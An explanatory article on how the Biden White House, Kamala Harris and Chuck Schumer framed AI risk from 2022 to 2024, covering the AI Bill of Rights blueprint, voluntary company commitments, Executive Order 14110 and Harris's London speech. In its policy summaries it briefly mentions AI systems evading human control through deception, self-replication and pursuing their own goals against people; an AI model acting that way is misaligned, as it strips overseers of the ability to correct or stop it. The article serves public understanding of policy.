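# How the Biden administration and Democratic leaders framed AI risk, 2022–2024

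## What did the Biden administration count as AI risk in 2022?

Between 2022 and 2024, President Joe Biden's White House, Vice President Kamala Harris and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, warned Americans about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They began with threats to civil rights and consumers. In 2023 they added biological weapons, cyberattacks and other mass dangers, while keeping their first concerns. People still debate whether the administration's choice of dangers, wording and remedies made AI safety, the work of preventing harm from AI, look like a Democratic cause.

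The Biden administration's first full statement on AI risk was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a 73-page white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Two ways of talking about danger

People who worried about AI before ChatGPT mostly used one of two vocabularies. The first describes present harms, the damage AI systems already do to people, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, fraud and fake intimate images. Civil rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it, as did privacy lawyers, investigative journalists, and computer scientists such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini and Gebru had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The central term in this vocabulary is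 algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people worse because of their race, sex, disability or another protected trait.

The other vocabulary is about scale, and its main terms are catastrophic risk and existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or damage on a mass scale, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Existential risk is the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. This is usually described as happening through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about these dangers, donors in the effective altruism movement paid for research on them, and some people inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic took them seriously. This kind of talk was rare in Washington.

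Researchers of present harms complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom software was already hurting. Those concerned with catastrophic risk answered that a danger can deserve preparation before it has ever happened. Both groups sometimes called their subject "safety", and people have disputed ever since whether that word covers present harms, catastrophic risk or both.

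### What a president can do alone

Only some of the documents discussed here imposed legal duties. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to write rules under existing laws, change what the government buys, and use existing statutory powers in new ways, including powers to demand information from companies. It cannot create a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

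Even a binding order may have little effect if nobody presses agencies to comply. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave an example in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*. In late 2020, President Donald Trump ordered civilian agencies to catalog their unclassified uses of AI. Twenty months later, nearly every department had supplied only its own name, the system's name and a description. Outsiders could not tell where the data came from or whether a contractor had built the system.

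The main events came in this order:

- October 8, 2021: two White House science advisers call for a "bill of rights" for AI.
- October 4, 2022: the White House publishes the Blueprint.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- June 21, 2023: Schumer sets out his plan for AI legislation.
- July 21, 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
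- November 1, 2023: Harris gives a speech on AI risk in London, and the administration announces an AI Safety Institute to test models.
- March 28, 2024: Harris announces binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.
- May 15, 2024: Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, publish a roadmap for AI policy.
- January 20, 2025: Trump, back in office, revokes Biden's order.

### Where the Blueprint came from

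Eric Lander, then Biden's science adviser, and his deputy Alondra Nelson opened the process with a *Wired* essay, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021). They argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. Their examples were face recognition that leads to wrongful arrests, mortgage software that infers race from a zip code, and a medical algorithm that kept Black patients from getting kidney transplants. They suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that violated such rights or hold federal contractors to them, or that Congress could pass new laws, but the finished document a year later required none of these measures.

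In between, the science office held six public panels, ran listening sessions that drew more than 300 people, and collected 130 written responses on face recognition and other biometric technology. Its partners for the panels included the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Gebru spoke at one of the panels. The office also met with companies, and its list of those meetings includes Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

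Nelson announced the result with two colleagues, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of the office's science and society division. In their launch post, they dedicated the document to people such as older Americans who lost health benefits after an algorithm changed, a student whom monitoring software wrongly accused of cheating, and fathers arrested because of a false face match. Nelson said in a statement carried by WRAL TechWire that the aim was to "put equity at the center and civil rights at the center". The administration used "equity" to mean fair treatment of groups that had been denied it, and Republicans later attacked it as ideology.

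Parts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights are easy to identify as Democratic. Its foreword ties the project to the racial equity order Biden signed on his first day in office. It also quotes Biden on the right to privacy, from his remarks on the Supreme Court decision that overturned *Roe v. Wade*. But the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the principles as fully consistent with Trump's 2020 order on government AI, and the Blueprint's definition of equity covers rural people and the persistently poor as well as racial and sexual minorities.

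### Which systems it covers

The science office declined to define AI. The Blueprint instead covers automated systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Almost any software that makes or aids decisions, collects data or interacts with people counts as an automated system, so the Blueprint's scope depends mainly on the potential impact. Rights include voting, free speech and privacy. Opportunities include schooling, housing, credit and jobs, and critical services include health care, banking, safety and government benefits.

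In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint. Venkatasubramanian argued that the government should ask "who's being affected and who's hurting" rather than whether a technology is called AI, because people stretch or shrink the term to suit themselves. For example, he said, people call logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, AI when they want to sell it but not when they would rather not disclose it. Engler added in the same conversation that many of the models behind mortgage and car-loan decisions are fairly simple and that a narrow definition would miss them.

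This was a sensible choice for the harms the office had in mind. It also meant judging risk by what a system does to a person in a particular setting, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. In 2023 the White House would write a test based on model capability.

### Five principles and one hiring tool

The science office's Blueprint cites a tool that ranked job applicants and had been trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. Most of them were men, and the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The endnotes cite a Reuters report on Amazon as the source.

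Under "safe and effective systems", the developer should consult the people the tool will assess, test it in conditions close to real use, and compare its results with those of the human process it would replace. Abandoning the tool has to be an option. The developer also should not treat data as relevant solely because of its historical connection to the outcome. That rule would be a problem for this product from the start, because it relies on data about past hires. After launch, the developer should keep monitoring performance and give outside evaluators access.

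Following the principle on algorithmic discrimination would have caught the chess club problem. Under it, the developer looks for proxies, which are items in the data that stand in for a protected trait, and removes them. The developer then compares outcomes by race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits, tries several models, and picks the one with the least adverse impact. If a gap remains, the employer should document a justification or reconsider using the tool, and should publish the assessment whenever possible.

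Under the data privacy principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a hiring tool should use only the information that the hiring decision strictly needs. Because employment counts as a "sensitive domain", the tool should also undergo an ethical review, and nobody should sell the data. An applicant's consent to one use of the data does not cover other uses.

"Notice and explanation" addresses a problem familiar to many job seekers, who don't know whether a person or a program rejected them. It calls for employers to tell applicants in advance that software will rank them, identify who built and runs it, and give a reason with the decision or soon after. That reason should reflect what the model actually did. For high-stakes decisions, developers should use only models whose full behavior they can explain beforehand, a standard that most modern neural networks would fail.

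Finally, an applicant should be able to opt out in favor of a human "where appropriate", and appeal to someone who can overrule the software. The employer should then correct the decision throughout the system and guard against repeating the error. It should also report how many people opted for a human and how long they waited.

### The evidence of harm

The Blueprint supports its principles with about 35 examples, with sources in the endnotes. The best documented is a health care algorithm that picked out patients for extra help by predicting their future need from past spending. Because Black patients generally had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm scored them as less needy than white patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. Researchers published the finding in *Science* and showed that predicting illness instead of cost would reduce the bias.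 Another peer-reviewed study found that a sepsis prediction tool used at hundreds of hospitals performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

Other cases come from journalists. More than 500 universities used a model that predicted which students would drop out. It used race as a direct input and rated Black students as high-risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white classmates. People flagged by a fraud detector for unemployment insurance over slight discrepancies in their files had wages withheld and tax returns seized, with no chance to explain. One hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and doctors who were afraid to override it sent her away without pain relief. The list also includes apps that generate fake nude images of real women.

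The examples vary in quality. The claim that a lender charged more to graduates of historically Black colleges rests on an advocacy group's report, and an entry about life insurers concerns what a company "might" do with social media data. Some entries are barely about AI. Colorado's unemployment office shut people out by requiring applicants to own a smartphone, which involved no machine learning. But the examples still support the main point, that these systems were in wide use and had hurt identifiable people.

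### What is missing

The Blueprint does not discuss biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, human extinction, or people losing control of an AI system. It mentions cybersecurity mainly as a research topic and as a kind of "passive computing infrastructure" outside its scope. It comes closest to describing a mass danger in an appendix, which lists electrical grid controls with traffic lights and industrial emissions systems as things that affect "the safety of communities". Engler wrote in Lawfare at the time that critical infrastructure got "relatively short shrift".

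People who worry about AI catastrophe would recognize some of the remedies: testing before release, outside evaluation, attention to deliberate misuse and a real option not to deploy. Nobody seems to have been thinking of chatbots that could help make a pathogen, though the scope test could be stretched to cover them as a threat to "access to safety". Language models at the time could write passable prose but did little else that alarmed officials. Venkatasubramanian, explaining why he distrusted definitions of AI, told Hendrix that what counts as AI in October 2022 "could change by November".

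Parts of the government also saw AI as a security issue. Three days after the White House science office released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. The security agencies had their own AI policies, and the science office deliberately left that area to them. But the public heard about AI risk mostly from officials focused on civil rights.

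### A bill of rights without legal force

A disclaimer in the Blueprint states that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The principles also leave agencies free to do whatever the law already allows, including in policing, intelligence and defense, and police may withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Yet the document's own examples of harm include wrongful arrests and predictive policing. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About made these exceptions its fundamental objection. Engler called the law enforcement gap disconcerting and noted that nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch.

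The more common complaint was that the document lacked force in general. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reported praise from the ACLU, but also that Khari Johnson of *Wired* had called the document "toothless against Big Tech". Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told dot.LA that the title was "grandiose" for something that is not a law. Engler liked the content but also thought the title was probably a communications error. Republicans, among others, later reused the title. The Chamber of Commerce had the opposite concern, warning that the document could handcuff American companies in global competition.

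The science office has no regulatory power, and its staff need lawyers in the room even to talk to regulators. "We don't make laws," Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix. He agreed with critics about the document's status, and said that if the team had waited for legislation it might never have published anything. Engler defended the document in Lawfare, arguing that enforcement was always going to fall to the agencies, several of which had already started. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had declared that lenders must explain a credit denial even when an algorithm made it.

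That defense depends on the agencies' powers, which are limited in hiring. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory tool, but not against the vendor that sells it to hundreds of employers. A Labor Department office can set guidelines for companies with federal contracts, which helps in some cases.

The document later gained some influence. Biden's 2023 order cited it, and when the White House issued binding rules for federal agencies in March 2024, Nelson said in a statement published by the Center for American Progress that the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation". Those rules covered the government's own use of AI. Under federal law, private employers that used ranking tools were still subject to the existing civil rights statutes.

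## What did the White House add in 2023?

In July 2023, Biden's aides got safety promises from AI companies. In October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which placed a legal duty on companies building the largest models. The duty mostly concerned the dangers the White House had added that year: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

### The officials behind the change

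Some White House staff were thinking about powerful AI well before ChatGPT. Ben Buchanan, who became a special adviser on AI, described that period in a late-2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that AI would matter for national security and that its progress depended on computing power. Their best evidence was a 2020 paper in which Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic worked out how language models improve with more computing power. The group spent 2021 and 2022 working to restrict chip exports to China. Officials justified the restrictions by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and Buchanan thinks they made sense whether or not AI became very powerful.

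Buchanan says that after ChatGPT's release, a 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose got non-technical people interested in AI. Buchanan later worked with the chief of staff's office on domestic policy. He estimates that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up its ability to handle AI.

In the interview, Buchanan talked much more about computing power, China and hacking than about extinction or loss of control. That may partly reflect the audience of ChinaTalk, which covers technology and national security. He also now advises Anthropic and other companies. But his account fits the documents of 2023, in which most of the new dangers were forms of threats that security agencies already worried about.

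Buchanan named Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, among the senior officials who protected this work. In an interview published by Fortune (2023), Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and the Cabinet discussed it at two more. The final Oval Office review of the AI executive order lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. Aides told Landers and Barr that former President Barack Obama also helped draft the order (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023).

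Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI. Fortune (2023) reported that it helped inspire the order, but Reed said only that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The White House had announced in July that it was working on an order, so the film was at most an added motivation.

### Eight promises from the companies

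Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. On July 21, Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce voluntary commitments by the seven companies. In a fact sheet released that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation.

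The text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It has eight promises under three headings.

| Heading | Promise | Main dangers it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Test models with internal and outside red teams | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; AI control of physical systems; self-replication; bias |
| Safety | 2. Share information with governments and other companies | Dangerous capabilities; attempts to get around safeguards |
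| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Theft or leaks of powerful models |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Unsafe behavior and weaknesses that testing missed |
| Trust | 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Deception with fake media |
| Trust | 6. Publish each model's abilities, limits and test results | Inappropriate use; dangerous capabilities; unfairness |
| Trust | 7. Put research on societal risks first | Discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to children |
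| Trust | 8. Build AI that helps with major problems | Climate change, cancer and cyber threats, which AI is supposed to help solve |

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

The red-teaming promise most clearly combines the administration's two sets of concerns. Companies agreed to give "significant attention" to whether a model lowers barriers to making weapons and whether it discriminates. They also agreed to test whether models can copy themselves, which is the closest the document comes to addressing loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, welcomed the deal in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and highlighted the testing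 for biological, cyber and self-replication dangers. It didn't mention bias among its examples, and it hoped binding rules would follow.

Where a promise in the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful than any already released, so it exempted GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other chatbot then available. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. This closed a loophole, because under the July wording a company that never led the industry could sign and never build a covered model.

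In its September announcement, the White House (2023) presented the promises as a "bridge to government action" rather than a substitute for law. Nobody set a penalty for breaking them or a procedure for checking compliance.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications through the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

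The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had the least time. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%.

Average scores varied widely between promises. Companies scored 92% on marking AI-generated media, but half of them got this credit without doing much, because they made no audio or image models. They scored 34% on rewarding outside reports of flaws. Their lowest score was 17%, on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could publicly show that they had red-teamed for every catastrophic danger on the White House list, and only they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

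A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights, and they had promised publication only for the sixth commitment. Some barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

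The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored well because they were already doing these things. They blame vague wording for much of the difficulty in judging compliance, since it is unclear, for example, what "advancing privacy" requires.

### How Biden's order describes the dangers

Three months after the first commitments, Biden signed the executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 1 lists harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause or worsen: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced and disempowered workers, reduced competition, and, last, risks to national security. The list does not include extinction or loss of control.

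Section 2 then sets out eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure, with particular attention to biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.
2. The country should promote innovation and competition.
3. AI should support workers, who need a say in how employers use it.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumer protection law still applies when a company uses AI.
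6. The government must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. Agencies must manage the risks of their own AI and hire people who understand it.
8. The United States should lead internationally, on safeguards as well as on technology.

The fourth principle cites and continues the 2022 Blueprint, in a tone unusually personal for a legal document. Biden says his administration "cannot--and will not--tolerate" AI that disadvantages people who are already too often denied equal opportunity. The first principle uses the drier language of testing and security.

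The more striking passage is in the definitions. A "dual-use foundation model" is a model trained on broad data, usually without people labeling it, that has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many settings. It also has to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that seriously threaten national or economic security or public health and safety. The order gives three examples:

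- making it much easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The final example is loss of control, which the Blueprint had left out. Safeguards don't exempt a model, so one that could help someone make a nerve agent counts even if the company has trained it to refuse.

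### The duty to report

Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports within 90 days. Companies developing these models, or planning to, had to describe their training activities and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers, report who held the model weights and how the weights were secured, and submit red-team results. Until the government wrote testing guidance, companies had to submit results from any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

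The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. Trump and Biden had both used it during the pandemic. The AI security executive Neil Serebryany told Fortune (2023) that the government could sue companies that failed to comply. But the order only required companies to report. It did not require them to run the tests, pass them or get permission to release a model, so a company could release a model even after reporting an alarming result.

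A capability test is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds.

Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

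6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 10% below the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model under the temporary rule. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would have taken 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would have had to report it. The extra two trillion tokens are unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous, but the threshold has the advantage that a company can calculate in advance whether it will have to report.

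Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters in a single data center with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in a little under 12 days and the biological one in 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer.

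Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in January 2024 that her department was using the law to survey companies about new models and their safety data. Researchers tracking the order at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI could not establish which companies had to answer. They still listed the requirement as "in progress" that spring and noted resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

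### The AI Safety Institute

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, to write testing guidance. Two days later the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The Trump administration renamed the Safety Institute in 2025.

The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes tasks for the institute that again covered both kinds of danger. The institute was to develop ways to measure and reduce "dangerous capabilities" and to conduct tests itself. It was also to write technical guidance on watermarks, privacy, transparency and algorithmic discrimination for regulators to use in their own rules and enforcement. The institute was not itself a regulator, and it later got direct access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements.

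### What the order did about discrimination

Section 7, on equity and civil rights, gives instructions to government officials and has no equivalent of the reporting duty. The attorney general had to call a meeting of federal civil rights offices within 90 days and report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI. Housing officials had to explain how existing law applies to software that screens tenants, and two other departments had to publish advice or plans on automated decisions about public benefits.

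The order only "encouraged" the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider making lenders check their models for bias. The wording is weak partly because the order's definition of an agency leaves out independent regulators.

Much of section 4 is also guidance and studies, but besides the reporting duty, it required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. It also required agencies that fund biology research to make researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who follow a screening framework, so that it would be harder to order the parts of a dangerous virus. The section on civil rights imposed nothing comparable on AI developers.

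The administration did not necessarily care less about discrimination. Civil rights statutes already covered landlords, lenders and employers, with courts and agencies to enforce them, and much of section 7 is about applying those statutes to software. No equivalent law required anyone to tell the government that a chatbot could help make a pathogen. The administration could use the Defense Production Act for that purpose because the act concerns national defense, but it would have been a much less natural basis for compelling a bank to audit its loan software.

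The order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "discriminatory outputs", so NIST's guidance could have brought bias testing into the companies' reports. But the tests the order named for the period before that guidance did not cover bias.

Counting requirements gives a more even picture. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) lists 150 requirements for federal bodies, with 23 (15%) under safety standards, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction combined. The largest single policy area was hiring AI talent into government, with 21 requirements, and equity and civil rights was also near the top. However, 90% of the requirements in the safety section had deadlines, compared with 64% in the civil rights section, and the researchers' earlier work had found that agencies complete tasks with deadlines more often. The count also gives a single meeting the same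 weight as a demand for companies' test results, so it doesn't measure legal force.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Civil rights protections got their firmest backing within the executive branch, where the president had the most direct authority. The order directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Several of those practices came from the Blueprint.

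OMB released a draft in November 2023 and the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The memorandum defines two main categories of AI, and a system can belong to both. AI is "rights-impacting" if an agency mainly relies on its output for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, privacy, opportunities, or access to services such as housing and benefits. It is "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, or critical infrastructure. Software that helps decide who gets disability benefits would normally be rights-impacting, and software that controls a dam would normally be safety-impacting.

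Agencies had to assess the likely impact of either kind of system, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it. They had extra duties for rights-impacting systems, such as consulting affected groups, reducing unlawful discrimination and giving people a way to appeal to a human. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they got an extension or a waiver. They also had to appoint chief AI officers, whose work a new council coordinated (Desouza, 2026).

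The rules did not apply to national security systems. "Safety" also meant something different in them than in the reporting duty. OMB was concerned with AI that runs power grids or moves vehicles for the government. A private lab's model that could help design a weapon was outside OMB's rules unless an agency used it.

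## How did Harris and Schumer explain AI risk?

Harris and Schumer each gave a major speech on AI in 2023, warning of large-scale dangers as well as harm to individuals. Harris presented safety as something governments owe the public, while Schumer presented it mainly as a condition for innovation.

### Harris in London

On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Harris spoke for 16 minutes at the US embassy in London. The audience was around 250 people from companies, universities, civil society groups and other countries, according to Bilbassy-Charters's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (2023). Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which Harris would join the next day. Before the summit, he had warned of risks including humanity losing control of AI completely (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering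 at the U.K.’s AI Summit*, 2023).

In the White House transcript, Harris's argument has four steps:

1. AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale and help people make bioweapons that endanger millions of lives. People often call these threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and they demand global action.
2. Other threats are already causing harm, and to many people they "also feel existential".
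3. A faulty algorithm costs an older man his health plan. An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes. Biased face recognition sends a young father to prison. A flood of AI disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. After each example, Harris asked whether this was not existential for him, for her, for his family, or for democracy.
4. AI safety therefore has to address the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to humanity, individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

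The man without a health plan and the wrongly imprisoned father closely resemble people Nelson and colleagues had dedicated the Blueprint to a year earlier. Harris used the language of Sunak's summit to describe the administration's original concerns.

Harris never mentioned loss of control, although the order Biden had just signed covered it. Both of the mass dangers she named involve people misusing AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish accidents and misuse from the scenario Harris left out, in which AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests. They consider that scenario more prominent in the research literature.

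The measures Harris announced were broader. She promoted the new AI Safety Institute and the requirement to report safety tests, and called for legislation because some companies put profit ahead of safety when nobody regulates them. She also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to goals such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. None of the goals she listed specifically concerned catastrophic risk.

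### Does her argument work?

In Harris's argument, "existential" first refers to the survival of humanity and then, in the examples about individuals, to the ruin of one person's life. Losing a health plan can be a disaster for the man who needs it, but it isn't an existential risk in the usual sense. Harris partly allowed for this by saying that such threats "feel" existential.

The first step in Harris's argument is also imprecise. A bioweapon that endangers millions would be a catastrophe, but humanity could survive it. Many people who worry about extinction don't clearly distinguish it from catastrophe either. Swoboda and colleagues note that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, seems to use "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

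The example about democracy is harder to dismiss because existential risk includes a permanently ruined future as well as extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI systems could also increase the danger from other sources. If disinformation left governments unable to manage a nuclear crisis, it would be both a present harm and a contributor to existential risk. Harris could have made this argument but didn't.

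On a modest reading, Harris meant only that governments should address both kinds of danger. That claim doesn't depend on the wordplay, and it holds only if present harms are bad enough to deserve government action and work on them leaves enough money and attention for preventing catastrophes. Her office supported this reading in background notes that Bilbassy-Charters circulated to reporters. It rejected an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats and gave Harris's view that governments "can and must address both categories of harm".

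A stronger reading is that both kinds of danger deserve equal priority, but that claim requires comparing them, which Harris did not do. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in 10,000 chance of an AI-designed pathogen killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone defending equal priority could argue that the true probability is far lower, that present harms add up to something comparable, or that governments can reduce present harms much more with the same effort. The last argument is plausible in some cases, since officials know how to fix a benefits algorithm and have much less experience preventing an unprecedented attack.

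The next day, Harris moved somewhat closer to the stronger reading. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (Harris, 2023), she said that people should define existential threats partly by "who they may harm", so the definition might differ depending on who is involved. Taken literally, this would make almost any serious harm existential to somebody, and the word would no longer distinguish the dangers that worried Sunak. But she did not say that the two kinds of danger deserved equal priority, and the modest reading fits her words better.

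### How people responded

Politico called Harris's speech a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit, in an article that the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reprints. White House officials told Politico that Harris had intentionally added the passage on present harms. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, called the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown". He said the dangers of advanced models were also near-term, because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones.

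Some of the tension was about status. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, said the United States "definitely cut across the summit" with its announcements. But a British official said the US had told Britain about its safety institute months earlier, and Sunak told Harris that her speech was "incredibly significant".

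AI safety advocates disagreed about what Harris meant. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written when she became the likely Democratic presidential nominee in 2024, took her remarks on bioweapons and cyberattacks as evidence that she took existential risk seriously. It also welcomed her support for legislation. Some effective altruists thought this was too generous. They pointed out that she spent only two sentences on those dangers, which diplomacy at a British summit practically required, before changing the subject. Those sentences are weak evidence of her personal views, and the executive order she was promoting is a better guide to what the administration would do.

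The speech gave AI ethics researchers much of what they had been asking for. Months earlier, Gebru had criticized talk of extinction as a diversion promoted by people investing heavily in AI companies, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch had called for more attention to misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, led a coalition of technology, labor and competition advocates in thanking Harris for highlighting harms that AI was already causing. But Harris also called the mass dangers "profound" and, unlike Gebru, never described them as a diversion.

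Parts of the British press were scathing about the speech. In The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023), which also ran in the British edition, Angus Colwell called it "14 minutes of waffle". He objected that people already imprison the innocent and spread disinformation without AI. That is a weak reply, since software can repeat a human error across thousands of cases, as several of the Blueprint's examples showed. He had a stronger case in complaining that "not everything is about civil rights" when a technology might kill everyone. He also predicted that AI would become partisan, with Elon Musk and the "tech-y right" worried about extinction and people like Harris worried about bias. His colleague Freddy Gray attacked the speech before Harris had given it, so his article is evidence only of what her critics expected. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out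 measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*, by contrast, reported her argument without ridicule.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In the summer before Harris's speech, *Nature*'s editors repeated the complaint that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

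Swoboda and colleagues divided this argument into four claims. Its supporters say that warnings about existential risk increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies focus discussion on the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems instead of existing ones. The philosophers found no evidence for the first claim and argued that ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom more simply. They also noted that many academics and politicians with no corporate interests signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

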